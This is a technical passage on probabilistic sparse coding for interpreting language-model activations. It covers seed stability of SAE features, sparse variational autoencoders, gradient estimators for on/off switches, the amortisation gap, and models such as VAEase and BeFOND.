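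3. Check on new text that the matched features are active on the same tokens, for instance by requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 between their strengths.
4. Rotate the other dictionaries at random and repeat the matching, to see how many matches occur by chance.
5. Report the number of matches out of $R$, with a confidence interval and the settings used.

The third step matters because 0.7 is a loose threshold. The two features in the earlier ambiguous example had a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they would count as the same feature. This problem was small in Lim and colleagues' SAEs, where the strengths of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 and second-best matches had almost no correlation.

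The interval matters because $R$ is usually small. A feature that reappears in 17 of 20 runs has a rate of 85%, with a 95% interval from 62% to 97%. For a feature that reappears in two of two runs, the interval is 16% to 100%.

Lim and colleagues also offer a screen that needs less computation, a classifier that uses six statistics from a single run. It ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% when using only how often a feature was active. The classifier worked on larger Pythia models without new labels, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics. Getting the original labels still requires training with several seeds.

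### Why agreement between seeds is not a posterior probability

A stability of 85% doesn't mean that the feature has an 85% probability of being real. Training runs end up wherever gradient descent takes them from a random start, so they aren't samples from the posterior over dictionaries. Suppose one dictionary has a posterior probability of 99% and another has 1%, but training reaches the second from 70% of starting points. A feature found only in the second dictionary would have a stability of 70% and a posterior probability of 1%.

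Stability can also be low for real features. If a model had 100,000 real, equally useful features and each SAE learned a random 10,000 of them, each feature would appear in only 10% of runs.

Stability describes a dictionary column across training runs, so it also doesn't indicate whether a feature is active on a particular token. That is measured by an activation probability, which applies to one input given one dictionary. Multiplying stability by an activation probability doesn't give the probability that a concept is present.

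Some of the features that reappear most reliably may be among the hardest to detect with confidence on a given token. In Lim and colleagues' study, the best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to be. Crowded features also overlap, which makes them hard to tell apart.

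## Replacing per-input inference with a trained encoder

Gibbs sampling, mean-field updates and truncated EM all start again for every activation vector. Twenty rounds of updates take little compute for one token, but a lot for the billions of tokens in an SAE's training data. Amortised inference instead trains one network to predict the posterior from the activation vector, so each new input needs only a single pass. An SAE's encoder already predicts a single code this way, and a sparse variational autoencoder's encoder predicts a distribution over codes, which can include the probability that each feature is active.

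### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, but its encoder outputs a distribution. In the standard version, the encoder computes a mean $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$ for each strength. Training draws a random code from that distribution,

$$z_i = m_i + \sqrt{v_i}\;\xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from it. Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO, which you can also write as

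$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior.

Writing the draw as a mean plus scaled noise is called the reparameterisation trick. The random number $\xi_i$ doesn't depend on the encoder, so a small change in $m_i$ moves $z_i$ by the same amount, and training can compute how the loss changes.

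A standard VAE has a Gaussian prior, and its codes aren't sparse. *Sparse-Coding Variational Auto-Encoders* (Barello, Charles and Pillow, 2018) uses a Laplace prior instead, but still can't produce exact zeros.

It also seems to learn poor dictionaries. In *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024) trained VAEs with 512 features on natural image patches. With a Laplace prior and a linear encoder, only 19% of the features carried any information about the image. For the rest, the encoder returned the prior, which makes their share of the KL penalty zero.

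### A spike-and-slab encoder

Tonolini and colleagues (2020) gave both the prior and the encoder's distribution a spike at zero. The encoder now outputs three numbers per feature: an activation probability $q_i$, and a mean and variance for the strength if the feature is active. With a prior activity of $\pi$ and a standard Gaussian slab, the KL penalty has an exact formula, which Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, give as

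$$\sum_i \Big[\, q_i \log\frac{q_i}{\pi} + (1-q_i)\log\frac{1-q_i}{1-\pi} + \frac{q_i}{2}\big(v_i + m_i^2 - 1 - \log v_i\big) \Big]$$

The first two terms together measure how far the switch's distribution is from its prior. The last term measures how far the strength's distribution is from the slab, and it is weighted by $q_i$ because the strength matters only when the feature is on.

Suppose $\pi$ is 1%. A feature with an activation probability of 0 has a penalty of 0.01. A feature with an activation probability of 90%, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of about 7.2, of which 3.8 comes from the switch and 3.4 from the strength. The encoder should therefore raise an activation probability only when doing so improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty. Unlike the penalty in an SAE, this one has separate terms for how often a feature is active and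 how strong it is.

### Why an on/off choice blocks gradients

Training draws a switch by picking a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and turning the feature on if $u < q$. A tiny change in $q$ almost never changes the result, so the computed gradient is zero. But the expected loss changes with $q$ at the rate $L_{\text{on}} - L_{\text{off}}$, where $L_{\text{on}}$ is the loss with the feature and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss without it.

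The score-function estimator estimates this rate by multiplying each draw's loss by the derivative of that draw's log-probability. It is correct on average but very noisy, and *A hitchhiker's guide to Poisson gradient estimation* (Ibrahim, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this noise as the reason for considering other estimators. For example, if $q$ is 1%, $L_{\text{on}}$ is 10 and $L_{\text{off}}$ is 11, the true rate is −1. The estimator returns 1,000 on 1% of draws and −11.1 on the rest, a standard deviation of about 100. It would take about 10,000 draws to reduce the random error to the size of the true rate. Subtracting a baseline of 11 from the loss reduces the standard deviation to about 10, which is still ten times the size of the true rate.

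**Gumbel-Softmax** replaces the switch with a smooth version:

$$\tilde s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $\tilde s$ stays to 0 or 1. At a temperature of 1, the gradients are smooth but belong to a different model, in which a feature with $q$ = 1% has an average switch value of 3.7%, nearly four times too high, and is never exactly off. At a temperature of 0.1, only about 0.6% of that feature's draws fall between 0.05 and 0.95, and most of the gradient comes from those few. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the gradient's bias but increases its variance.

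**Hard-concrete gates** stretch the smooth switch slightly, for instance to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This produces exact zeros and keeps a smooth region in between for the gradient. The bias remains because training still uses partly open gates, and a gate gives no gradient when its value is cut off. The activation probability also changes. With that range, $q$ = 10% and a temperature of 1, the gate is nonzero 55% of the time. The probability of being nonzero has a simple formula and is the one to report, rather than $q$.

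**Straight-through** estimation computes the loss with the real on/off switch, then calculates the gradient as if the switch were continuous and equal to $q$. The gradient has little noise but can be badly biased. Suppose the other features leave 0.4 unexplained in a feature's direction, and the feature would have a strength of 1. The squared error is 0.16 with the feature off and 0.36 with it on, so leaving it off gives the better reconstruction. But the straight-through gradient is, on average, $-2(0.4 - q)$, which raises $q$ until it reaches 40%. At that point the average code fits perfectly, although no individual code does. A KL penalty would lower this probability but would not remove the bias in the gradient.

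SAEs have a linear decoder, and that allows a way round all of this. Vafaii and colleagues point out that, with a linear decoder, the expected squared error has an exact formula whenever the strengths have a known mean and variance. For independent spike-and-slab strengths and features of length one, it works out as

$$\mathbb{E}_q\|x - Dz\|^2 = \|x - D\bar z\|^2 + \sum_i \big[\, q_i v_i + q_i(1-q_i)\,m_i^2 \,\big], \qquad \bar z_i = q_i m_i$$

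Nothing in this formula is random, so we can differentiate it directly during training. In the example, the straight-through gradient leaves out the term $q_i(1-q_i)m_i^2$. Sampling is necessary only when the loss isn't a squared error through a linear decoder, for example when it measures how the reconstruction affects the language model's later predictions.

### Learned thresholds

Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, get exact zeros without drawing a switch. Their encoder outputs the centre $m$ and scale $b$ of a Laplace distribution for each feature. Training draws a value from it and sets the strength to zero if the value lies within $\lambda$ of the centre. Otherwise, it moves the value towards the centre by $\lambda$. They prove that the result has exactly a spike-and-slab distribution, with activation probability

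$$q = e^{-\lambda/b}$$

The threshold has a gradient, but using that gradient shrank the encoder's outputs and made training unstable, so the backward pass skips the threshold with a straight-through estimator.

The experiment compared several encoders on 16 by 16 patches from Olshausen and Field's photographs, with 256 features and about 10% of them active. The baseline was FISTA, run separately on each patch. The first column of results is the L1 objective. The second estimates how improbable new patches are under the model, using 200 draws per patch. Lower is better in both.

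| Method | L1 objective | Estimated negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA | 101 | – |
| Thresholded Laplace | 194 | 1.13 |
| Thresholded Gaussian | 230 | 1.33 |
| Spike-and-slab, Gumbel-Softmax | 239 | 0.21 |
| Laplace | 579 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian | 1,350 | 0.22 |

Thresholding gives the best codes of any encoder, but their L1 objective is still nearly twice FISTA's. This comparison favours FISTA, which minimises that objective directly. On the second measure, the spike-and-slab model does best and the thresholded models do worst. This measure is more relevant to activation probabilities because it depends on the whole distribution. But a Gaussian VAE, whose codes contain no zeros, scores almost as well as the spike-and-slab model, so the measure doesn't test the active set.

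The formula for $q$ also gives a reason to distrust the thresholded model's probabilities. When $\lambda$ is the same for every input, the encoder can change a feature's activation probability only by changing the scale $b$, which is also the uncertainty about the feature's strength. If the prior probability of activation is 10%, the encoder can raise it to 90% only by making $b$ 22 times as large as under the prior. So it cannot represent a feature that is almost certainly on with a strength of almost exactly 2. Fallah and Rozell's other version removes this restriction by letting the encoder set $\lambda$ for each input, but it turned on more features and scored slightly worse on the L1 objective.

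The results in the table also depend on a training shortcut. For each patch, Fallah and Rozell drew 20 codes and trained only on the best one. This made the active sets more consistent between draws and the dictionaries more varied. But training this way ignores the other 19 draws, so it does less to make the encoder's probabilities accurate on average.

### Counts instead of strengths

The Poisson VAE comes from neuroscience, where a neuron's output is a number of spikes. Each feature's strength is a whole number drawn from a Poisson distribution whose rate $r_i$ the encoder predicts. The probability of a zero is $e^{-r_i}$, so the activation probability is $1 - e^{-r_i}$. The KL penalty grows with the rate once the rate exceeds its prior value, which favours sparse codes without a separate sparsity term.

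The drawback is that a single rate sets both the probability that a feature is active and its average strength. An activation probability of 95% requires a rate of 3, which means an average strength of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.7, so a feature can't be both almost certainly present and weak on average.

Vafaii and colleagues get gradients by simulating spike arrival times and counting the spikes that arrive before time 1, using a smooth sigmoid instead of a sharp cutoff. Their decoder was linear, so they could check this method against exact gradients. Across three image datasets and two encoders, the smooth version ended within 1% of the best loss, while straight-through gradients ended 7% to 13% above it.

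That result depended on a low temperature. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that, at a temperature of 1, the sigmoid raises the average count by 31% and lowers its variance by 42%. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so spikes that arrive long after the cutoff still add a little to the count. Replacing the sigmoid with a cubic curve that does reach zero makes the average exact for temperatures up to 1, but leaves the variance 26% too low. They also looked for a rule to set the temperature and found none, because the best value depended on both the rate and the loss.

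On natural image patches, the Poisson VAE used about 98% of its 512 features and learned edges like those from classical sparse coding. But its reconstructions were much worse than those of the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which finds a code for each input by letting overlapping features suppress one another. When Vafaii and colleagues kept the Poisson VAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with LCA, the error fell almost to that of a dictionary trained with LCA from the start. Most of the extra error therefore came from the encoder, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the dictionary was the main problem in their SAEs.

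The successor model dropped the encoder. In *Brain-like variational inference* (2024), Vafaii, Galor and Yates update the logarithm of each rate, $u$, step by step:

$$u \leftarrow u + D^\top x - D^\top D z$$

Here $z$ is a fresh draw of counts at the current rates. The first added term is each feature's score, and the subtracted term removes the part that active features already explain. This iterative model beat the version with an encoder, even when the encoder was a deep convolutional network, and it had 25 times fewer parameters. Its trade-off between accuracy and sparsity was statistically indistinguishable from LCA's.

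I would not read its final rates as activation probabilities, because each step uses the previous answer as its prior and applies the same $x$ again. That makes sense for a brain receiving new light at every moment, but with a single activation vector it counts the same evidence many times, and the original prior loses its influence.

### Learning from clean examples

An inverse problem is the task of reconstructing something hidden from an indirect, noisy measurement, such as a cross-section of a body from X-ray readings. To solve such problems, Solomon and colleagues train two VAEs, an ordinary one for the measurements and a spike-and-slab one for the clean images. A third network maps the measurement VAE's code to the image VAE's code. Given a new measurement, the trained networks quickly produce a distribution over sparse codes, and from it a range of possible images.

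The vsPAIR paper tests its method on filling in missing parts of images, computed tomography, and finding the initial temperatures in a heat-flow problem. It reports that the active features corresponded to the main parts of each reconstruction and that the uncertainty was concentrated in those features. This is close to what interpretability researchers want from a probabilistic code. But vsPAIR learns from measurements paired with correct answers, which a language model's activation vectors don't have.

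### The amortisation gap

An encoder can lose accuracy in two ways. First, most sparse VAEs assume that features are independent given the input, which rules out the exact posterior when features overlap. Second, the encoder may not produce the best independent approximation. This second loss is called the amortisation gap. For models that return a single code, it is the distance between the encoder's code and the best code.

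O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE's encoder must have such a gap. They assume that $x = Dz$ without noise, that there are more features than dimensions, and that any two features can be active together. They also assume that compressed sensing could recover every code. For positive strengths and a ReLU encoder without biases, the proof goes as follows:

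1. Suppose that the encoder recovers every code. With feature $i$ active alone, its score must equal its strength.
2. Now activate feature $j$ as well. The scores are linear, so feature $i$'s score changes by whatever feature $j$ contributes to it. The correct strength hasn't changed, so that contribution must be zero.
3. This holds for every pair, so each feature's encoder direction must be perpendicular to every other feature.
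4. The matrix of all these contributions, $WD$, then has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, which gives it rank $N$. But it passes through only $M$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $M$. Since $M < N$, this is impossible.

The three features from the first section, $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$, are an example of this problem. To read the first without interference from the other two, the encoder needs a direction perpendicular to both. Those two span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

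This worst-case result shows only that the encoder gets some codes wrong. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier theorems guarantee success on most random codes when the encoder starts near the right dictionary. The proof also requires exact strengths, but an encoder can get the active set right despite some interference if a threshold separates the interference from real activity.

Their experiments suggest that the gap matters in practice. They made artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, and measured the correlation between true and recovered feature strengths. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with one wide hidden layer reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary, the hidden layer again improved the result by nearly 10%, and optimising each code separately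 worked best. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three models with 16,896 features on GPT-2 activations. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder lowered the reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the number of active features from 36 to 31. Automated descriptions of that model's features had a median accuracy score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the SAE and LCA, although the researchers suspect that they trained LCA poorly.

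The higher scores mean the features are easy to describe, which somewhat eases Bricken and colleagues' worry about stronger encoders, but the language model may still not use those features.

### Why one projection is not enough

Proposition 4.1 in the 2026 paper by Vafaii and colleagues concerns activation probabilities directly, whereas O'Neill and colleagues' theorem concerns codes. The proposition assumes the simplest probabilistic model, in which each feature is independently on or off, an active feature always has the same strength, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Suppose feature $i$ overlaps another feature without being parallel to it. Then no function of a single projection, $f(w \cdot x + b)$, equals the exact activation probability of feature $i$ for every $x$, whatever the direction $w$ and however complicated the function $f$.

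Two features are enough to see why. Let the length of $d_i$ be the feature's strength, and define

$$a_i = \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + d_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2, \qquad c = d_1 \cdot d_2$$

Relative to "neither", the active sets "1 only", "2 only" and "both" have posterior weights $e^{a_1}$, $e^{a_2}$ and $e^{a_1 + a_2 - c}$. Adding up the sets with and without feature 1 gives its log-odds:

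$$\log\frac{p(z_1 = 1 \mid x)}{p(z_1 = 0 \mid x)} = a_1 + \log\frac{1 + e^{a_2 - c}}{1 + e^{a_2}}$$

Now ask which way to move $x$ to raise these log-odds fastest. The answer is the gradient,

$$d_1 + \big[\text{sigmoid}(a_2 - c) - \text{sigmoid}(a_2)\big]\, d_2$$

The bracket is the probability that feature 2 is on if feature 1 is on, minus the probability that feature 2 is on if feature 1 is off. When $x$ makes it obvious whether feature 2 is present, the bracket is close to zero and the best direction is $d_1$. When feature 2 is in doubt and the overlap is positive, the bracket is clearly negative and the best direction tilts away from $d_2$. A function of $w \cdot x$ can change only along $w$, which is the same for every $x$, so it can't match a gradient whose direction changes with $x$.

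With more features, the proof uses two regions far from the origin. In one, $x$ leaves no doubt about any other feature, so $w$ must be parallel to $d_i$. In the other, $x$ leaves only one overlapping feature in doubt, along with any features parallel to it, and this tilts the gradient away from $d_i$.

We return to the rain and sprinkler example, with wetness measured on both the lawn and the roof. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's only. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. In both cases below, the lawn's wetness is 2. The roof's wetness is 1.5 in one case, halfway between dry and wet, and 3 in the other.

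| Method | Rain, roof 1.5 | Sprinkler, roof 1.5 | Rain, roof 3 | Sprinkler, roof 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 29.2% | 29.2% | 96.1% | 3.3% |
| Best independent approximation | 22.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| Best single projections | 21.8% | 13.9% | 95.8% | 6.4% |

Projecting onto the sprinkler's own direction would ignore the roof and give the same answer whether the roof is wet or uninformative. The best single projection subtracts some of the roof's wetness from the lawn's. It subtracts the same proportion for every input, so the sprinkler's estimated probability is less than half the correct value when the roof is uninformative and nearly twice the correct value when the roof is wet. Averaged over all observations, the divergence from the exact posterior is 0.022 for single projections and 0.009 for the best independent approximation.

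Vafaii and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, repeated updates beat every single-projection encoder on this average. For features of equal strength, the condition holds if that strength is less than twice the noise's standard deviation. With stronger features there can be several competing solutions, as in the earlier two-feature example, and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee therefore covers features that are hard to see in the noise, but may not cover the strong ones that SAEs usually report.

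### Reading probabilities off an ordinary SAE

Proposition 4.1 covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once they use a fixed threshold, because each feature's output in these SAEs depends on one projection of the activation vector. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, where whether a feature is active depends on every other feature's score. TopK can still select the wrong features because it ranks scores without considering overlap between features. A strong but unrelated feature can displace a present one, while a near-duplicate of a present feature can be selected.

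The log-odds formula shows how large the error can be. For a fixed score on feature 1, the log-odds that it is active are $a_1$ if feature 2 is clearly absent and $a_1 - c$ if feature 2 is clearly present. Suppose each feature's strength is five times the noise's standard deviation and their cosine similarity is only 0.1, so that $c$ is 2.5. A score that gives feature 1 an 80% probability of being active when feature 2 is absent then gives it a 25% probability when feature 2 is present.

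Calibrated probabilities are still possible. Someone who knew the true active sets could collect all the inputs with a given score and count how often the scored feature was on. If feature 2 is present in 30% of those inputs, the scored feature is on in 63% of them. Reporting 63% for that score is perfectly calibrated, although it is too low for some inputs and far too high for others. The calibrated probability also depends on the mix of inputs. If feature 2 becomes more common and is present in 80% of the inputs with that score, the probability falls to 36%, and a monitor that still reports 63% is overconfident.

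Using more than one score would help, because $x$ affects the posterior in this model only through the full set of scores $d_i \cdot x$. With two features, the two scores are enough to compute the posterior exactly. A rule that uses a feature's score and those of its closest neighbours could correct much of the error without new inference for each input. Fitting either this rule or a single-score rule by counting still requires artificial data, where the active sets are known.

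## Fitting probabilistic models to language-model activations

Most of the probabilistic models described so far were fitted to image patches or artificial data. Three recent projects fitted them to activation vectors from language models. In one, the model failed as soon as its random sampling was turned on. Another found shorter codes, and the third beat standard SAEs on two benchmarks.

### Adding a KL penalty to a TopK autoencoder

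*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) combines a TopK SAE with a Gaussian VAE. The encoder outputs a mean $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$ for each strength. During training, the model samples each strength from the Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest. Baker and Li hoped this noise would favour general features. A noisy strength can carry only limited information, so the fine distinctions between near-identical features should disappear first.

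With a standard Gaussian prior, the KL penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(m_i^2 + v_i - 1 - \log v_i\big)$$

Public versions of the code fix every variance at 1, which reduces the penalty to $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i m_i^2$. They also pass the means on directly instead of sampling. The result is an ordinary TopK SAE with an L2 penalty on the feature strengths.

Baker and Li confirmed this by giving both versions the same weights and the same data. The losses agreed to within three parts in ten million. Separately trained models still differed because the two programs did not match in five details, such as the starting length of the decoder's columns. After matching all five and training each version from 13 seeds, they found no measurable difference. When two of the details were unmatched, the explained variance was 0.828 for one version and 0.846 for the other, so small gaps between published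 SAEs may come from details like these.

An L2 penalty, taken here as half the sum of squared feature strengths, doesn't favour general features. One feature with a strength of 2 adds 2 to the penalty, while two identical features with a strength of 1 each add only 1 in total. The L2 penalty is therefore lower for duplicates, whereas an L1 penalty would be the same in both cases.

In an earlier report on the same project, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their variational SAE reconstructed activations less accurately than a TopK SAE and had many more dead features, which never activate. They described the variational SAE as sampling with a variance of 1, but if they used the fixed-variance code, it never sampled. They blamed the KL penalty for the dead features. The later, controlled comparison suggests the opposite. About 75% of the plain TopK SAE's features were active at less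 than a tenth of the average rate, compared with almost none when the L2 penalty was added.

The earlier report also described the variational features as slightly more robust. Baker and Li later scored one such model on two standard benchmarks, after reducing the TopK baseline to the same number of live features. The variational model did better than the baseline at removing a misleading association from a classifier (0.10 versus 0.02), but worse at disrupting one chosen classifier without affecting others (0.11 versus 0.19).

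### Why sampling scrambled the active set

When Baker and Li let the encoder learn its variances and turned sampling on, explained variance fell from 0.900 to 0.329 with a KL weight of 0.0001, and to zero with a weight of 0.01. Removing the KL penalty raised it only to 0.351, so sampling caused about 96% of the drop to 0.329.

This happens because the noise is added before the features are selected. In a trained TopK SAE with $k = 256$, the gap between the 256th and 257th largest scores was typically 0.0001 and rarely above 0.0006. The smallest noise standard deviation the code allows is 0.05, more than 80 times 0.0006, so the noise determines which borderline features are selected.

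The noise also causes features far from the cutoff to be selected. If all 2,048 features in the dictionary had a mean of zero, noise alone would push one in eight of them more than 1.53 standard deviations from zero, enough to fill all 256 places. A real feature needs a mean well above that level to be selected reliably. In one trained model, 24% of the selected features had a mean of exactly zero, and another 47% had means outside the 256 largest. Only the remaining 29% would have been selected without noise.

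Two passes over the same token then produce very different sets of active features. The table gives their agreement as a Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For TopK, two randomly chosen sets would have an index of 0.067.

| Initial noise (standard deviation) | TopK: variance explained | TopK: agreement | JumpReLU: active features | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: agreement |
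|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| None | 0.900 | 1 | 270 | 0.921 | 1 |

An agreement of 0.109 means the two active sets share about 50 of their 256 features, compared with 32 by chance. At the lowest noise level, they share only about 116.

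JumpReLU is more stable because a feature only has to pass its own threshold and doesn't compete for a limited number of places. But strong noise made it miss its target of 256 active features by pushing scores below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. Where sparsity stayed near the target, reducing the noise hardly changed agreement but raised the explained variance from 0.679 to 0.785. So errors in which features are selected can't be the only problem. Noise presumably also corrupts the strengths of correctly selected features.

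The frequency with which a feature is selected over many passes would not be an activation probability. A feature with a mean of zero would still be selected on some passes, and changing the amount of injected noise would change the frequency even if the activation vector stayed the same. The Gaussian prior also has no spike, so the model has no "off" state whose probability the passes could estimate.

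Baker and Li tested a single-layer language model, GELU-1L, with one dictionary size and one value of $k$ (256), which is half the number of dimensions in the activation vector and much larger than the 64 that SAEs often use. The 256th strongest feature is bound to be weak, so a smaller $k$ might leave a wider gap in strength at the cutoff and perform less badly.

One suggestion is to make the selection of active features itself random, for example with Gumbel-Softmax switches, or to use a spike-and-slab prior. *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, an informal write-up, tests Gaussian, Laplace and spike-and-slab priors on the same small model without a TopK rule. All 8,192 features stayed active whatever the settings. This is expected with the Gaussian and Laplace priors, which never produce exact zeros. A spike-and-slab encoder should produce them, so the implementation is probably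 at fault, and more work could fix it, according to the write-up.

### VAEase: using the variance as a gate

An ordinary Gaussian VAE has a different problem with absent features. When a feature is absent from an input, the encoder returns the prior for its strength, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the decoder receives pure noise for that feature. With a linear decoder, this noise adds $v_i\|d_i\|^2$ to the expected squared error. The decoder can avoid this error only by shrinking the column $d_i$ to zero, which removes the feature for every input. The VAE therefore tends to use the same set of features for all inputs.

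Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, fix this with one extra multiplication. Their model, VAEase, passes the decoder

$$\tilde z_i = (1 - \sqrt{v_i})\, z_i$$

in place of $z_i$. If the standard deviation $\sqrt{v_i}$ is 1, the decoder receives exactly zero. If it is 0.02, 98% of the strength gets through. A feature can now be off for one token and on for the next without any change to its column.

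Lu and colleagues considered data that lie on several smooth surfaces, and a VAEase model with at least as many latent dimensions as the surfaces have in total. They proved that as the decoder's noise goes to zero, the best possible model reconstructs the data almost perfectly and uses as many active dimensions for each input as the surface it lies on has. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this model, but training came close on artificial data. For three flat four-dimensional surfaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 active dimensions, while an L1 SAE used 10, 11 and 8, and an ordinary VAE used 13 for each.

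They then trained the models on about two million activation vectors from a Pythia model, each with 512 dimensions.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average active dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase has both the lowest error and the fewest active dimensions, so it isn't trading one for the other. The size of its advantage over L1 is less certain. Lu and colleagues separated active from inactive dimensions with a cutoff that makes each group as uniform as possible. L1 strengths may not fall into two clear groups, and on handwritten digits they didn't, so L1's count of 38.2 active dimensions depends on the counting method.

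A shorter code also isn't necessarily more interpretable. If two concepts usually occur together, a single feature for the pair shortens the code but doesn't distinguish them. In the extreme case, a VAE with a powerful enough decoder can reconstruct a finite training set from a single active dimension, whose value acts like a serial number for each example. A linear decoder prevents this but still allows merged features. Lu and colleagues didn't examine what any feature responded to, and say explaining language models was outside the scope of their work.

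The gate, $1 - \sqrt{v_i}$, measures how precisely the encoder has determined a feature's strength. It is not the probability that the feature is active, although it usually lies between 0 and 1. In a plain Gaussian model with one feature of length one, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.05, the posterior standard deviation is 0.22 for every input, so the gate would be 0.78 even if the most probable strength were zero. In VAEase, the decoder also depends on $v_i$, which the encoder computes from $x$. The model therefore has no fixed rule for how codes produce activation vectors, and so no exact posterior with which to compare the gate.

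### BeFOND: inferring which features are on

BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues published in October 2026, models uncertainty about whether each feature is active. Each $z_i$ is either 0 or 1, so an active feature always contributes its whole column, and the column's length fixes the feature's strength. The approximate posterior gives each feature an independent activation probability $q_i$.

If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the part of the free energy that depends on these probabilities is

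$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dq\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\|d_i\|^2 + \beta \sum_i \Big[ q_i\log\frac{q_i}{\pi_i} + (1-q_i)\log\frac{1-q_i}{1-\pi_i} \Big]$$

The first term is the error of the average reconstruction. The second is the extra error of actual codes, in which a feature with $q_i = 0.5$ is either fully on or fully off. The third is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. Because the formula is exact, BeFOND does not need to sample codes, which avoids the noise that ruined Baker and Li's model.

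Inference changes each feature's log-odds, $u_i = \log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$, at the rate

$$\dot u_i = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[\, d_i \cdot x \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, q_j \Big] \;-\; \beta\Big(u_i - \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}\Big)$$

- $d_i \cdot x$ is the feature's score.
- $\frac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2$ is a built-in hurdle. Adding a whole column reduces the error only if $x$ extends more than halfway along it.
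- The sum does the explaining away. Each probable feature that overlaps feature $i$ lowers its log-odds.
- The last term pulls the log-odds back towards the prior.

With $\beta = 1$ and a fixed prior, the process stops at a mean-field solution like those in the section on computing the posterior, but it takes different steps to get there. Ordinary gradient descent on $u_i$ would multiply the whole right-hand side by $q_i(1-q_i)$. For a feature with a 0.1% probability of being active, this makes the step about a thousand times smaller, however strong the evidence. BeFOND cancels this factor by using the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probability distribution.

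### BeFOND: learning rare features

The dictionary update is

$$\Delta D \;\propto\; \big(\langle x q^\top\rangle - D E\big)\, E_p^{-1}$$

The angle brackets denote an average over a batch of inputs. The diagonal entries of the matrix $E$ are how often each feature is on under the posterior, and the other entries are how often each pair is on together. The part in parentheses is Lewicki and Olshausen's learning rule, described earlier. The new part is $E_p^{-1}$, the inverse of the same matrix calculated from the prior. For a feature that doesn't interact with others, multiplying by $E_p^{-1}$ divides the update by the feature's prior activity. BeFOND can also learn the noise variances, from the average squared errors, and the prior activities, from the average activation probabilities.

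Suppose one feature is active on 10% of inputs and another on 0.01%. An ordinary gradient averages over all inputs, so it corrects the common feature's column 1,000 times as fast. Vafaii and colleagues prove that BeFOND corrects every column at the same rate if the codes stay fixed during the update and $E_p$ equals $E$. Adam, the optimiser that trains most SAEs, partly compensates by rescaling each gradient, but they show that in a simplified setting it still corrects the slowest direction at least $\sqrt{1000}$ (about 32) times as slowly as the fastest.

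The condition $E_p = E$ is hard to meet because a fixed prior that treats features as independent can't match how real features occur together. But during inference, BeFOND normally replaces the prior with its latest posterior for that input. Once the probabilities settle, $E_p$ and $E$ nearly agree, so this replacement helps the learning rule even though it distorts the probabilities, as discussed below.

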